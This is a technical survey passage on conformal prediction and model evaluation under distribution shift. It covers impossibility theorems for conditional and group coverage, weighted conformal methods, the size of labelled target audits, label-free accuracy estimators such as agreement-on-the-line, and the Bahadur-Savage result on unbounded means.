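The coverage guarantee is an average over patients. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. Intervals with 95% coverage may be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they are right often enough for older patients to bring the average to 95%. A patient would rather have *conditional coverage*, which means 95% coverage among people with exactly the same age, history and symptoms.

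Vovk in 2012 and Lei and Wasserman in 2014 proved that no useful method can guarantee conditional coverage, meaning coverage at the chosen rate for each input, under all distributions. As Barber and colleagues restate the theorem, if a method has conditional coverage for every distribution and almost every input, then its intervals have infinite expected length at almost every input that has probability zero on its own. When inputs are continuous, every input has probability zero on its own.

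We can see why by comparing two worlds for any input x and any outcome y, however implausible. World A has the real distribution. World B is the same, except that all patients in a tiny neighbourhood of x have outcome y. If one patient in a billion falls in that neighbourhood, 10,000 calibration cases have almost the same distribution in both worlds, with a total variation distance of at most 0.00001. Conditional coverage in world B requires the interval near x to contain y with probability 95%, so in world A it must contain y with probability at least 94.999%. The same holds for every other y, so the expected length is infinite. With ten possible labels instead of a number, the set must contain at least 9.5 labels on average. A method that ignores the data can match this coverage and average size by listing every possible outcome 95% of the time and none otherwise.

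The theorem does not apply to inputs that recur. Lee and Barber (2021), in *Distribution-free inference for regression*, determined how often inputs must recur for a related task, giving a confidence interval for the average outcome at a new input. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, this average is the probability of disease given the film. Suppose that in world A every film carries a 50% probability of disease, while in world B a coin toss for each film sets its probability to either 0% or 100%. If no film occurs twice, the data look the same in both worlds. An interval with 90% coverage in both worlds must therefore include both 50% and either 0% or 100% at least 80% of the time, whatever the sample size.

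Repeated films would settle the question, because in world B a film has the same label every time it appears. For M equally likely inputs and n samples, Lee and Barber proved that the intervals can shrink as n grows only if M is below about n², which is when repeats are common. They also proved that the best possible width is then proportional to M^(1/4)/n^(1/2). With 10,000 samples and a million inputs, the intervals can shrink even though the sample contains only about 1% of the inputs. The lower bound on width is the same even if the input distribution is known in advance.

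### Coverage for groups of a minimum size

A weaker requirement is coverage for every group of patients that makes up at least a share δ of the population. Barber and colleagues first point out an easy way to achieve this, which is to reduce the method's overall miss rate from α to αδ. For example, if a method misses 0.5% of all patients and a group contains 10% of all patients, then at most 5% of that group can be misses, even if all the misses fall in it. Overall coverage of 99.5% therefore guarantees 95% coverage for every group at least that large.

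Their main theorem shows that for continuous inputs this crude solution is essentially the best one. Let L(p) be the shortest average length that reaches coverage p for someone who knows the distribution. A method that guarantees 1 − α on every group of share δ, for all distributions, has an expected length of at least

min over c between 0 and 1 of [ (1 − α)/(1 − cα) · L(1 − cαδ) ].

Setting c = 1 gives the crude solution. Smaller values of c describe methods that sometimes return an empty set and use longer intervals otherwise. If outcomes follow a bell curve of the same width for every patient, then for α = 5% and δ = 10% the minimum length occurs at c = 1, and the intervals must be 43% longer than ordinary 95% intervals. For groups of 1% (δ = 1%), they must be 78% longer. The ordinary interval around the true mean already covers 95% of every group here, so the extra length only protects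 against other distributions, which the method cannot rule out.

The proof shows that such a method must also cover groups defined partly by the outcome. For example, the 10% of patients whose outcomes are most extreme for people with their features are not a legitimate group in the population, because membership depends on the outcome. But in a long list of patients drawn from the population, no two patients share exactly the same features. The features alone therefore identify the patients with extreme outcomes, which makes them a legitimate group within the list. Drawing 1,000 samples from a list of a trillion patients differs from drawing them from the population by a total variation distance of at most about one in a million. The method must therefore cover 95% of that 10% of patients, which leaves at most 0.5% of all patients uncovered.

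Prediction intervals can stay close to the ideal length if the user restricts the groups in advance. For a fixed list of age bands, calibrating each band separately is enough, and 95% coverage requires at least 19 cases per band. For overlapping groups, such as all patients within some distance of a given one, Barber and colleagues compute a threshold for every sufficiently large group that contains the new patient and use the highest. The resulting intervals are nearly the best possible of their type when the VC dimension of the collection of groups is small compared with δn/log n. If the dimension is so large that the groups can separate almost any 2n + 2 points in every way, the lower bound above applies again. For groups defined by distance, this happens with 500 cases and 1,001 features. Barber and colleagues do not settle whether the highest threshold can be computed efficiently.

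### From groups to shifts

Coverage on a group is the same as coverage under a shift to that group. If a clinic admits only patients over 70 from the general hospital's population, then T is S restricted to that group, so the density ratio is 1/δ inside the group and 0 outside it.

The connection extends to milder shifts. Under covariate shift, the miss rate on T is the average over S of each input's miss rate times its density ratio. If the ratio never exceeds 10, this average is largest when T puts all its weight on the tenth of inputs with the highest miss rates. So for continuous inputs, 95% coverage on every group that makes up at least 10% of S is equivalent to 95% coverage under every covariate shift with a density ratio of at most 10. The theorem on groups therefore implies that, without further assumptions, a method that must work for all these shifts without seeing data from T can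 do little better than aim for 99.5% coverage on S.

A method can do much better when it is given the actual shift. In the earlier example, 20% of the general hospital's patients are over 70, compared with 80% at the geriatric clinic. Suppose the sets miss the true label for 2.5% of younger patients and 40% of older ones. Coverage is then 90% at the hospital but only 67.5% at the clinic. The clinic-to-hospital density ratio is 4 for older patients and ¼ for younger ones. Tibshirani, Barber, Candès and Ramdas showed in 2019 how to use these ratios in *weighted conformal prediction*.

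The method weights each calibration film by its density ratio. It weights the new film the same way but treats its score as infinite. The threshold is the lowest score such that films at or below it carry at least 90% of the total weight.

With 200 calibration films, 160 younger patients contribute a total weight of 40 and 40 older patients contribute 160. A new older patient adds 4, bringing the total to 204. Calibration films with a combined weight of up to 16.4 may lie above the threshold, so four of the 40 older patients' films can. With only 20 films in the same proportions, the total is 24, and the calibration films have a combined weight of 20, below the required 21.6. The threshold for older patients is therefore infinite, and their prediction sets include every label.

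If the 201 films are shuffled and there is no shift, each is equally likely to be the new one. Under the shift, a film's probability of being the new one is proportional to its density ratio, so the weights correct exactly for the lost exchangeability. The result holds for any sample size and any model, but it requires covariate shift and exact density ratios. It also requires S to contain the kinds of inputs that T does, so it does not help with the infants.

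### When nobody knows the density ratio

Survey designers may know the density ratio because they chose how often to sample each group, but a hospital usually has to estimate it from unlabelled films. Qiu, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2022), in *Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift*, proved that when the ratio is unknown, no useful method can guarantee its coverage at a finite sample size.

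Their method receives labelled samples from S and unlabelled samples from T. It must work for every pair of distributions that have densities and satisfy covariate shift, provided that T puts no probability where S has none. If its average coverage on T is always at least 1 − α, then for every such pair and almost every possible outcome y,

P( the set for a random target input contains y ) ≥ 1 − α.

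Under the PAC guarantee, the set must contain almost any given value with probability at least 1 minus the sum of the permitted miss rate and the permitted failure probability. If both are 5%, the set must contain almost any given blood pressure, including impossible ones, at least 90% of the time. A similar result holds for discrete labels, so a set with 90% average coverage over ten labels contains at least nine of them on average.

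The proof turns the prediction set into a statistical test. Covariate shift means that, once the input is known, the label gives no information about whether a case came from S or T. Given one labelled target case, the test rejects this hypothesis when the label lies outside the prediction set. The coverage guarantee ensures that if covariate shift holds, the test rejects with probability at most α. Shah and Peters proved in 2020 that for continuous inputs, no test of this kind can reject with probability above α under any alternative. So even if target labels were drawn at random from an arbitrary range of values, the set would still have to contain them with probability at least 1 − α. The method doesn't use target labels, so it must produce the same large sets when covariate shift holds.

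The odd and even points from the impossibility theorems for learning help explain this. Suppose T's inputs differ from typical source inputs only in a distant decimal place, and S produces such inputs once in a trillion draws. Under covariate shift, T can then have labels that almost never appear in the source sample, and no sample of realistic size would reveal the difference between the inputs. The density ratio on these inputs is enormous, but if the user knows the ratio is at most 10, the sets with 99.5% source coverage are still valid on T.

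*Doubly Robust Calibration of Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift* (2022) contains a related theorem for average coverage. It shows that a valid prediction set of finite size requires knowing either the covariate shift or the distribution of the outcome given the input.

Both papers therefore give a weaker guarantee, *asymptotic* coverage, which approaches the target level as the sample grows. Qiu and colleagues train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs and convert its output into a density ratio. If the two samples are the same size, an input with an 80% probability of coming from the target has a ratio of 4. They also estimate how often a given threshold misses the true label at each input, then combine the two estimates so that errors in one matter less when the other is accurate. This is consistent with their negative result because the sample size needed depends on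 the distribution. The method also assumes that the density ratio is bounded and that the estimates converge fast enough, which usually requires some smoothness.

They applied it to HIV risk in South Africa, with urban and rural communities as the source and communities on the edge of towns as the target. They chose the threshold using 5,136 participants from each population and aimed for 95% coverage. Their method reached 94.1%, compared with 93.0% for conformal prediction without weights. The 95% confidence interval for their result was 93.4% to 94.7%, so sampling error in the evaluation probably does not explain the shortfall. They suggest that the covariate shift assumption may not hold exactly in these data.

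### Coverage for every class under joint shift

Average coverage can also be high when prediction sets fail on a rare disease. If 5% of patients have pneumonia, sets that never include it can still have 95% coverage. *Class-conditional coverage* requires 90% coverage among the patients with each true label. Without a shift, a method can achieve this by calibrating a separate threshold for each class. The same thresholds remain valid under label shift, because the distribution of scores within each class stays the same.

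Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* that, under joint shift, two target distributions can be consistent with the same source distribution and the same unlabelled target inputs but require different thresholds. Any method without target labels that covers every class under both must therefore use unnecessarily large sets under one of them.

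The construction needs two regions of inputs, A and B, one class, and two possible worlds. In both worlds, some inputs in B belong to the class, but the model gives them low scores for it. The model gives every input in A a higher score for the class than it gives those inputs in B. The inputs in A all belong to the class in one world, and none do in the other.

The infants' films fit this pattern. They make up 20% of the target, and the model considers pneumonia unlikely for all of them. Suppose that adults with pneumonia make up another 4%. If the infants are ill, pneumonia accounts for 24% of all films, and 90% coverage allows the sets to miss 2.4%. Even if all the misses are infants, the sets must include "pneumonia" for at least 88% of the infants' films. If the infants are healthy, the method sees the same data and includes the label just as often, although it is wrong every time. This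 adds at least 0.176 labels to the average set size over all films. In the notation of Han and colleagues, the extra size is

β = m(θ − α)/θ,

where m is the share of inputs in A and θ is the share of the class that lies in A when those inputs belong to it. More unlabelled films do not help, and neither does randomising the sets. Robust conformal methods, which protect against every shift up to a stated size, accept a similar increase deliberately.

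Han and colleagues also simulated 180 pairs of such worlds. The output was identical within every pair, and the measured values matched the formula to within 0.006. The theorem already implies this result, so the simulation mainly checks the implementation.

### The cost of a target audit

A *target audit*, a labelled sample from T, supplies the missing information. The procedure of Han and colleagues takes m labelled target cases from each of K classes and chooses one of the m scores in each class as that class's threshold. This score must be high enough that the class's coverage falls below 1 − α with probability at most δ/(2K), where δ is the permitted failure probability for the whole audit. If no score is high enough, the threshold is infinite and every prediction set includes that class.

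The smallest audit that gives finite thresholds uses the highest score in each class. For 90% coverage, this score is too low only if all m cases fall among the 90% of the class with the lowest scores, which has probability 0.9^m. With 60 classes and 95% confidence, δ/(2K) is 0.05/120, or about 0.0417%. Since 0.9⁷³ is 0.0457% and 0.9⁷⁴ is 0.0411%, the audit needs

74 labels per class, or 4,440 in total.

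The factor of 2 reserves half of the failure probability for the guarantee that the thresholds are not much too high. A user who cares only about validity could use all of it for coverage, which would lower the minimum to 68 labels. A single class would need 36 labels under the original rule. An ordinary conformal threshold is finite from nine labels onward, but its 90% coverage is an average over calibration samples and is not guaranteed jointly for the 60 classes.

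A finite threshold may still be far too high. With 74 labels for a class, a threshold set at the highest score covers 98.7% of that class on average. Keeping the coverage of all 60 classes between 90% and 95% requires about 6,200 labels per class under a simple bound in the paper, or roughly 1,200 under the exact binomial calculation that Han and colleagues recommend.

If every threshold must be accurate to within ε, the total number of labels is of order

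K · log K / ε².

Han and colleagues proved that this order is enough when the scores are not too sparse near the threshold, and that no procedure with fixed numbers of labels per class can improve on it in general. Their lower bound pairs the classes and uses a hidden coin toss to decide which class in each pair has slightly higher scores, so anyone with accurate thresholds could work out every toss. The chance of misjudging one pair falls exponentially with ε² times its number of labels, so getting all the pairs right requires a number of labels per class that grows with log K. The bound does not cover audits in which the auditor chooses which class to label next as the audit proceeds, and it concerns the accuracy of the thresholds rather than the size of the sets.

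These figures assume that the auditor can request cases from a particular class. If labels come from an unsorted stream, collecting 74 examples of a class that makes up one case in a thousand takes 74,000 labels on average. In a simulation with 345 classes, each class needed 91 labels, or 31,395 in total. When that many labels came from a stream in which the most common class was ten times as frequent as the rarest, an average of 59% of the thresholds were still infinite.

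### Experiments on actions and images

Han and colleagues compared two methods that use only source labels, one with a single threshold and one with a separate threshold for each class. The target coverage was 90%. Three tests use human action recognition from skeleton data (NTU), with a shift to new people, new camera angles, or a different sensor and data set (N-UCLA). The other three use fixed image classifiers, with a shift to noisy pictures (CIFAR-100) or from clip art or sketches to realistic images (Office-Home and DomainNet). Each cell gives the single-threshold result first and the separate-threshold result second.

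| Shift | Classes | Average coverage | Worst class | Labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTU, new people | 60 | 88.1% → 88.1% | 69.9% → 77.2% | 3.85 → 4.74 |
| NTU, new camera angles | 60 | 92.4% → 92.8% | 80.3% → 87.5% | 4.17 → 5.21 |
| NTU to N-UCLA | 5 | 50.1% → 49.4% | 0.0% → 0.1% | 0.72 → 0.75 |
| CIFAR-100, added noise | 100 | 83.8% → 82.4% | 38.7% → 66.9% | 2.56 → 3.61 |
| Office-Home, clip art to real | 65 | 98.1% → 97.4% | 19.2% → 86.4% | 1.56 → 3.31 |
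| DomainNet, sketches to real | 345 | 97.2% → 94.5% | 45.6% → 61.7% | 4.88 → 13.93 |

On Office-Home, sets built with a single threshold cover 98.1% of all images but only 19.2% of those in one class. Separate thresholds correct most of this failure but double the size of the sets. On DomainNet, they help the worst class but reduce the mean coverage of the weakest tenth of classes from 86.9% to 78.0%, and the sets nearly triple in size. With the new sensor, neither method works, and many sets are empty. The source thresholds alone are not enough to predict which of these outcomes will occur. These results are consistent with the impossibility theorem but do not test it, because nobody established what kind of shift was present in each case.

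Another simulation deliberately applied a correction for covariate shift to data with pure label shift and 60 classes. This correction, which reweights by the density ratio of the inputs, covered the worst class only 80% of the time, compared with 89% for separate thresholds set for each class on source data.

Han and colleagues then added target labels to the test with new people. They first set ordinary thresholds separately for each class, using 19 target labels per class. Mean coverage of the weakest tenth of classes was 75.7%, below the 79.3% achieved with source labels alone on the same split, perhaps because 19 scores determine a 90% threshold very imprecisely. Target labels did better only from about 42 per class. The audit with the joint guarantee produced its first finite thresholds at 74 labels per class, as calculated. Its sets were 4.4 times as large as those from ordinary thresholds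 based on the same labels at 79 labels per class, and still 2.25 times as large at 149.

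## Can accuracy on new data be estimated without labels?

The audit of Han and colleagues needs many target labels because it sets a separate threshold for every class. Often a user only wants to know a finished classifier's accuracy on T. The user usually has labelled source films and unlabelled target films already, so an estimate based on these alone would require little or no new data collection. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved that no such estimate works in general, even for someone who knows S and the distribution of target inputs exactly.

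### The same films, two error rates

Here is the winter epidemic example again, with made-up counts. Of 1,000 source films, 50 come from patients with pneumonia. A shadow appears on 30 of these 50 films and on 57 of the other 950. Even among patients with the shadow, most don't have pneumonia, so the classifier with the lowest source error always answers "no pneumonia". It is wrong on 5% of source films. In use, the shadow appears on 222 of 1,000 films.

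If label shift caused this, pneumonia has become more common and 300 of the 1,000 target patients are ill. If covariate shift caused it, a patient whose film shows the shadow still has a 34% chance of pneumonia, a patient whose film doesn't has a 2% chance, and about 94 patients are ill. The classifier's error is 30% under label shift and 9.4% under covariate shift. Both explanations fit the source data and the unlabelled target films perfectly, so no calculation from these data can be used to determine which error is correct.

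The general proof works the same way. Suppose two labellings of the target, A and B, both fit the available information. A classifier that answers 0 wherever label 1 is more probable under A than under B, and 1 wherever it is less probable, errs more often under A on each of these inputs. Its total error is therefore higher under A, although the data are identical. In the epidemic example, label shift makes pneumonia more probable on every film, so this is the classifier that always answers "no pneumonia". Conversely, if the information determines the probability of each label at each input, any classifier's error can be calculated by averaging its probability of error over the target inputs.

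Garg and colleagues conclude that estimating accuracy is as hard as identifying the best classifier for the target distribution. Strictly, it is a little harder, because you can know the best classifier without knowing its accuracy. If the probability that an X-ray shows pneumonia could be either 60% or 90%, "pneumonia" is the best answer either way, but its chance of being wrong could be 40% or 10%.

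The theorem concerns methods that must work for every classifier, and for a particular classifier the two explanations may give the same error. A classifier that reports pneumonia whenever the shadow is present has an error of about 16.2% under both. In a similar example with bell curves, the errors are equal when the arrangement is symmetrical. Garg and colleagues claim that the errors in that example differ for every classifier, but their calculation contains a sign error. Such agreement doesn't help a user who cannot rule out joint shift, because if the target labels can be anything, any classifier may be right on every target film or wrong on every one.

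### Confidence and disagreement

Without labels, practical estimators rely on an assumption about the model's behaviour. Most classifiers attach a confidence to each answer, and the simplest estimator uses the average confidence on the target films as its estimate of accuracy. This works only if the confidences match the frequency of correct answers on T, which a match on S does not ensure.

Garg and colleagues proposed *average thresholded confidence* instead. Suppose a classifier makes 500 mistakes on 10,000 source films, and its 500 least confident answers are those with confidence below 0.72. If 1,200 of 10,000 target films fall below 0.72, the method estimates a target error of 12%. The method only requires that there are as many correct answers below the cut-off as wrong answers above it, in both the source and the target data, so the films below the cut-off need not be the misclassified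 ones.

They proved that this balance holds in a simple model, which can be illustrated with numbers. Suppose each film has a reliable sign of its label, with a strength spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a hospital tag that usually points to the right label. The classifier uses both, and when the tag is wrong, it errs if the sign is weaker than 0.2. The tag is wrong on 10% of source films, so the source error is 2%. Confidence is lowest where sign and tag nearly cancel, so the cut-off picks out the films with a wrong tag and a strength between 0.1 and 0.3, which are also 2% of the total. If the tag is wrong on half of the target films, the true error and the estimate both rise to 10%. But if the signs in the target are also fainter, with strengths only up to 0.25, the true error is 40% and the estimate is 30%.

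Another method trains the same network twice from different random starting points and uses how often the two copies disagree as the estimate of their error. Suppose 80% of such copies would answer "pneumonia" for a certain kind of film. Two copies then disagree on these films 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. If 80% of the patients with such films have pneumonia, a random copy is also wrong 32% of the time. If none of them do, the copies still disagree 32% of the time, but a random copy is wrong 80% of the time.

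Garg and colleagues measured how far each estimate was from the true target accuracy. The table gives the average gap in percentage points after the confidences were adjusted on source data.

| Target data | Average confidence | Disagreement | Thresholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs, natural shift | 6.89 | 4.77 | 2.85 |
| CIFAR-10, artificial corruptions | 11.91 | 6.55 | 3.87 |
| ImageNet photographs, natural shifts | 6.02 | 6.23 | 0.80 |
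| ImageNet, artificial corruptions | 8.51 | 6.32 | 4.89 |
| Satellite images (FMoW) | 12.84 | 5.74 | 2.72 |
| Product reviews (Amazon) | 2.38 | 17.87 | 1.59 |
| Online comments (CivilComments) | 11.03 | 16.65 | 7.14 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 14.81 | 24.42 | 3.50 |
| Living-17, familiar subgroups | 10.46 | 9.87 | 4.21 |
| Living-17, new subgroups | 26.11 | 23.53 | 11.39 |
| Nonliving-26, familiar subgroups | 16.14 | 16.63 | 10.26 |
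| Nonliving-26, new subgroups | 29.87 | 29.56 | 18.26 |

Thresholding did best throughout, and on many shifts its estimates were accurate enough to be useful. They were much less accurate when the target contained subgroups missing from the training data, as the infants are missing from the adult hospital's films. *ALSA* (Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues, 2025) estimates accuracy from the network's raw outputs, which retain more information than the final probabilities, and reports good results across a wide range of shifts. But these outputs still do not show whether the infants are healthy or ill.

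### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour rules to large neural networks, and plotted each model's target accuracy against its source accuracy. On many benchmarks the points lay almost exactly on a straight line. If shifts in practice were as bad as the theorems allow, source accuracy would be a poor guide to target accuracy. The last column gives R², the share of the variation in target accuracy that the line accounts for.

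| Source and target | What changes | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 | photographs collected afresh | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 to CINIC-10 | photographs from another collection | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10-C | artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet to ImageNet-V2 | photographs collected afresh | 219 | 0.996 |
| YCB-Objects | lighting and texture of rendered objects | 39 | 0.975 |
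| FMoW | later satellite images, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam, pretrained models | new wildlife cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, trained from scratch | new wildlife cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

The line is straight on a *probit* scale, which converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 95% becomes 1.645. For CIFAR-10.1, one fit multiplies the source value by 0.842 and subtracts 0.216. A model with 95% source accuracy therefore has a predicted value of 1.169, which converts back to 87.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10.1. Training for longer or on more data moved models along the same line.

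Fitting this line requires target labels, but Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found a way to estimate it without them in *Agreement-on-the-Line*. They measured how often pairs of neural networks gave the same answer, first on source inputs and then on target inputs. Where accuracies lay on a line, these agreement rates did too, and the two lines nearly coincided. One can therefore fit the line to the agreement rates and apply it to a model's source accuracy to estimate its target accuracy. For CIFAR-10.1, the agreement line has slope 0.857 and intercept −0.205, which gives an estimate of 88.6% for the same model.

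Baek and colleagues compared a refined version of this method with thresholding. The last two columns show the average gap in percentage points.

| Target | R², accuracy | R², agreement | Agreement method | Thresholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 1.11 | 1.21 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.999 | 0.996 | 3.93 | 4.35 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 2.06 | 1.14 |
| CIFAR-10-C, fog | 0.995 | 0.996 | 1.45 | 1.78 |
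| FMoW | 0.998 | 0.995 | 1.30 | 1.53 |
| iWildCam | 0.738 | 0.424 | 4.95 | 12.12 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.263 | 0.226 | 5.47 | 11.93 |

The user needs at least three models, which can be snapshots from a single training run. The accuracy and agreement lines appear to have matching slopes only for neural networks, and nobody has fully explained why they match. On CIFAR-10.2, both lines fit the data extremely well, but they don't match exactly. At 95% source accuracy, the accuracy line gives 83.6% and the agreement line gives 87.6%.

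Baek and colleagues recommend first checking that the agreement rates lie on a line. If they do not, as with Camelyon17, the estimate is unreliable. This check would have caught the bad cases in their table, but it cannot catch every bad case, because agreement rates do not depend on the labels. If every target label in a two-class task were reversed, the agreement line would not change, but a model with 88% target accuracy would fall to 12%.

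### Where the line breaks

Real data can also produce milder failures than reversed labels. Camelyon17 contains tissue samples from several hospitals, and the task is to find tumours in samples from a new hospital. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% source accuracy had target accuracies ranging from about 50% (chance) to 95%.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) looked more closely at the same data in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They retrained the last layer of ten trained networks, using ten random seeds and one to ten passes through the data for each, which gave 1,000 classifiers. They also trained 24,000 more with a method that pushes classifiers to rely on different features. Among classifiers built on the same network, higher source accuracy often went with lower target accuracy. The pattern disappeared when they pooled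 all ten networks and kept only the classifiers trained for ten passes, which may be why earlier studies missed it. They also found inverse relations in four of five other datasets.

Their explanation is a feature that helps on S and misleads on T, like the hospital tag. The more a model relies on the tag, the better it does at the first hospital and the worse it does at the second. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy training data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to reverse the relation. Misleading features also make the label-free version less accurate. In *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023), agreement matched accuracy almost perfectly without such features, but with them the agreement rates were higher than the accuracies, so an estimate based on agreement would be too high.

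Average accuracy on a target set can hide subsets on which models with higher source accuracy do worse. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard target sets for such subsets and found some that made up more than half of the target set. In one case, according to MIT LIDS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics*, some of the best chest X-ray models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another, although their average there was high. Such a search will always find some examples that better models get wrong, so the existence of these subsets is weak evidence of a problem. Their size is stronger evidence, as is the finding that the images in them share recognisable features.

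### Are the worst cases realistic?

One could object that the impossibility theorems describe shifts that don't occur in practice. The straight lines are evidence for this, since hundreds of models, some of them very different from each other, followed the same line on shifts that nobody had designed to be easy. According to one theory that Teney and colleagues cite, the lines arise because the shifts are mild, with each input about as likely under T as under S, and because weaker models rarely get right what stronger ones get wrong. A hospital whose new patients resemble its old ones may well satisfy both conditions.

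But the benchmarks are not a random sample of deployments. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many popular benchmarks show a linear relationship between accuracy on the original and shifted data because they leave out harmful shifts in misleading features. If so, the relationship partly reflects how researchers chose the data.

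If an estimator's errors on 19 past shifts are known and the next shift is exchangeable with those 19, its next error will exceed all the earlier ones with probability at most 1 in 20, by the same ranking argument as in conformal prediction. This guarantee needs no target labels, but it assumes that deployments resemble each other in the relevant way. The average-case theory of Dong and colleagues makes a similar assumption when it takes the distribution over tasks as known. Someone who had tested thresholding only on familiar subgroups of Living-17 would have expected an error of about 4 points, but the error on the new subgroups was 11 points.

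### Newer models

Most of these figures come from image classifiers of 2021 and 2022, but later work covers models pretrained on large general datasets. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) found that language models fine-tuned for answering questions follow one line in both accuracy and agreement, even when they started from different pretrained models. For image models, its agreement method had an average relative error of 2% on CIFAR-10.1 and 15% on corrupted ImageNet pictures, after leaving out some corruptions with poorly correlated agreement. *CNS-Bench* (2025) still found a link between source and target accuracy for image classifiers under gradually increasing disturbances. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) treats this link as so common among language models that it removes the effect of source performance before comparing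 results on different targets.

A model's confidence is a less dependable guide to its accuracy. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) followed a model through training and found that confidence and accuracy rose together on familiar data. But on unfamiliar data, the snapshot with the best accuracy was among the worst by perplexity, which measures how little probability a model gives to the correct output. The share of inputs that a detector judges familiar is not a reliable guide either. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) compared fifty versions of a radar-image classifier and found no significant correlation between this share and accuracy on most datasets.

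A second model can provide evidence about accuracy that the first model's outputs don't. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) takes this approach, on the grounds that a model's own outputs become unreliable under shift. In *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*, Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) asked large language models to predict where text classifiers would err in 15 domains. The resulting rankings of domains tracked true accuracy better than rankings based on drift in the data. They were more reliable when the domains differed a lot in accuracy and when the language model's predictions matched the classifier's real mistakes, though a user can't check this last condition without labels.

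Two models that make the same mistakes will agree even when both are wrong. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) measured how much more pairs of language models agree than expected. This excess rose from 0.056 for pairs of 2024 models to 0.178 for pairs of 2026 models. Agreement with human readers rose at a similar rate, but from a lower level. Some comparisons use ten or fewer pairs of models, so the trend is tentative. If it continues, agreement between two models will be weaker evidence that either is right.

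### The price of a small audit

Estimating accuracy from a random sample of labelled target cases requires none of these assumptions. In the infant example, thirty labelled films are enough to distinguish the two worlds, where the error in use is either 4% or 24%. If the hospital concludes that the error is 24% whenever the classifier gets four or more of the thirty wrong, it will be mistaken less than 5% of the time in either world.

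Estimating the error rate precisely takes more labels than distinguishing two distant values. With 200 labels, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% margin of plus or minus 9.6 percentage points. An exact binomial calculation gives a narrower interval when errors are rare. For example, 10 mistakes in 200 give a 95% interval from 2.4% to 9.0%.

A label-free estimate can also be judged by how many labels a random audit would need to match it. On the new subgroups of Living-17, thresholding was off by 11.4 points on average. A random audit of 13 labels has an average error of at most 11.3 points, whatever the true accuracy. On the natural shifts of ImageNet, an audit would need about 2,000 labels to match thresholding's error of 0.8 points if the true accuracy were 70%. A label-free estimate can therefore save a great deal of labelling or almost none, and the user does not know which before labelling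 some target data. With an audit, the user can calculate the margin of error beforehand.

The hospital can also combine the two. Suppose an automated judge marks every target answer as right or wrong, and experts check a random 200 of its verdicts. The hospital then corrects the judge's error estimate for the whole set by the average discrepancy on those 200. The corrected estimate is right on average, however inaccurate the judge is. If the classifier errs on 10% of films and the judge's verdict is wrong on 4%, the standard error is at most 1.4 points, compared with 2.1 for the 200 labels alone. In practice, the gain depends on the method. In *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026), an estimate based on a judge reduced the error of the labels-only estimate by a factor of 3.4 with 50 labels and 1.8 with 200, while another way of combining the two increased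 the error.

The audited cases must also be new to the model, which is hard to ensure for a system trained on much of the internet. *Toward a Theory of Evaluability* (Talwar, 2026) showed that an evaluator who sees only the model's answers on possibly familiar test cases can measure its accuracy only if a small number of inputs account for nearly all use. Some tasks, such as pronouncing words, come close to this. In one collection of online posts, 10,000 words made up nearly 93% of all word occurrences, so a test on those words covers most of what a speech system will have to pronounce, even if they were all in its training data. Chest X-rays do not repeat in this way, so the hospital has to label new ones, and label more when its patients change.

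## What can be tested about a model or a training algorithm when the distribution is unknown?

A labelled audit gives a valid margin of error because each answer is scored 0 or 1, so no single film can move the average much. The hospital may care more about the average harm per film, measured, say, in compensation paid, and harm has no obvious upper limit. Without a limit, no number of labelled films can show that the average harm is low, even when S and T are the same.

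### A mean that no sample can bound

Suppose an audit of 10,000 films finds no harm. The films could come from world A, where harm is always zero, or from world B, where one film in a billion causes ten billion units of harm, so the average harm is 10. A sample of 10,000 films from world B has a 99.999% chance of containing no harmful films. If a test wrongly certifies "average harm below 1" at most 5% of the time in world B, it can certify this at most 5.0001% of the time in world A, where it is true. Making the harm in world B rarer and larger brings this limit down to 5%. The hospital could do equally well by ignoring the data and certifying at random 5% of the time.

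Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, proved the general result for any collection of distributions in which every distribution has a finite mean, every number is the mean of some distribution, and any mixture of two members is also a member. If a test of the hypothesis that the mean equals m wrongly rejects at most 5% of the time for every member with mean m, then it also rejects at most 5% of the time for every other member. The proof relies on the fact that replacing a tiny share of any member with extreme enough values moves its mean to m. A sample of fixed size almost never contains any of those values, so the test rejects about as often as before.

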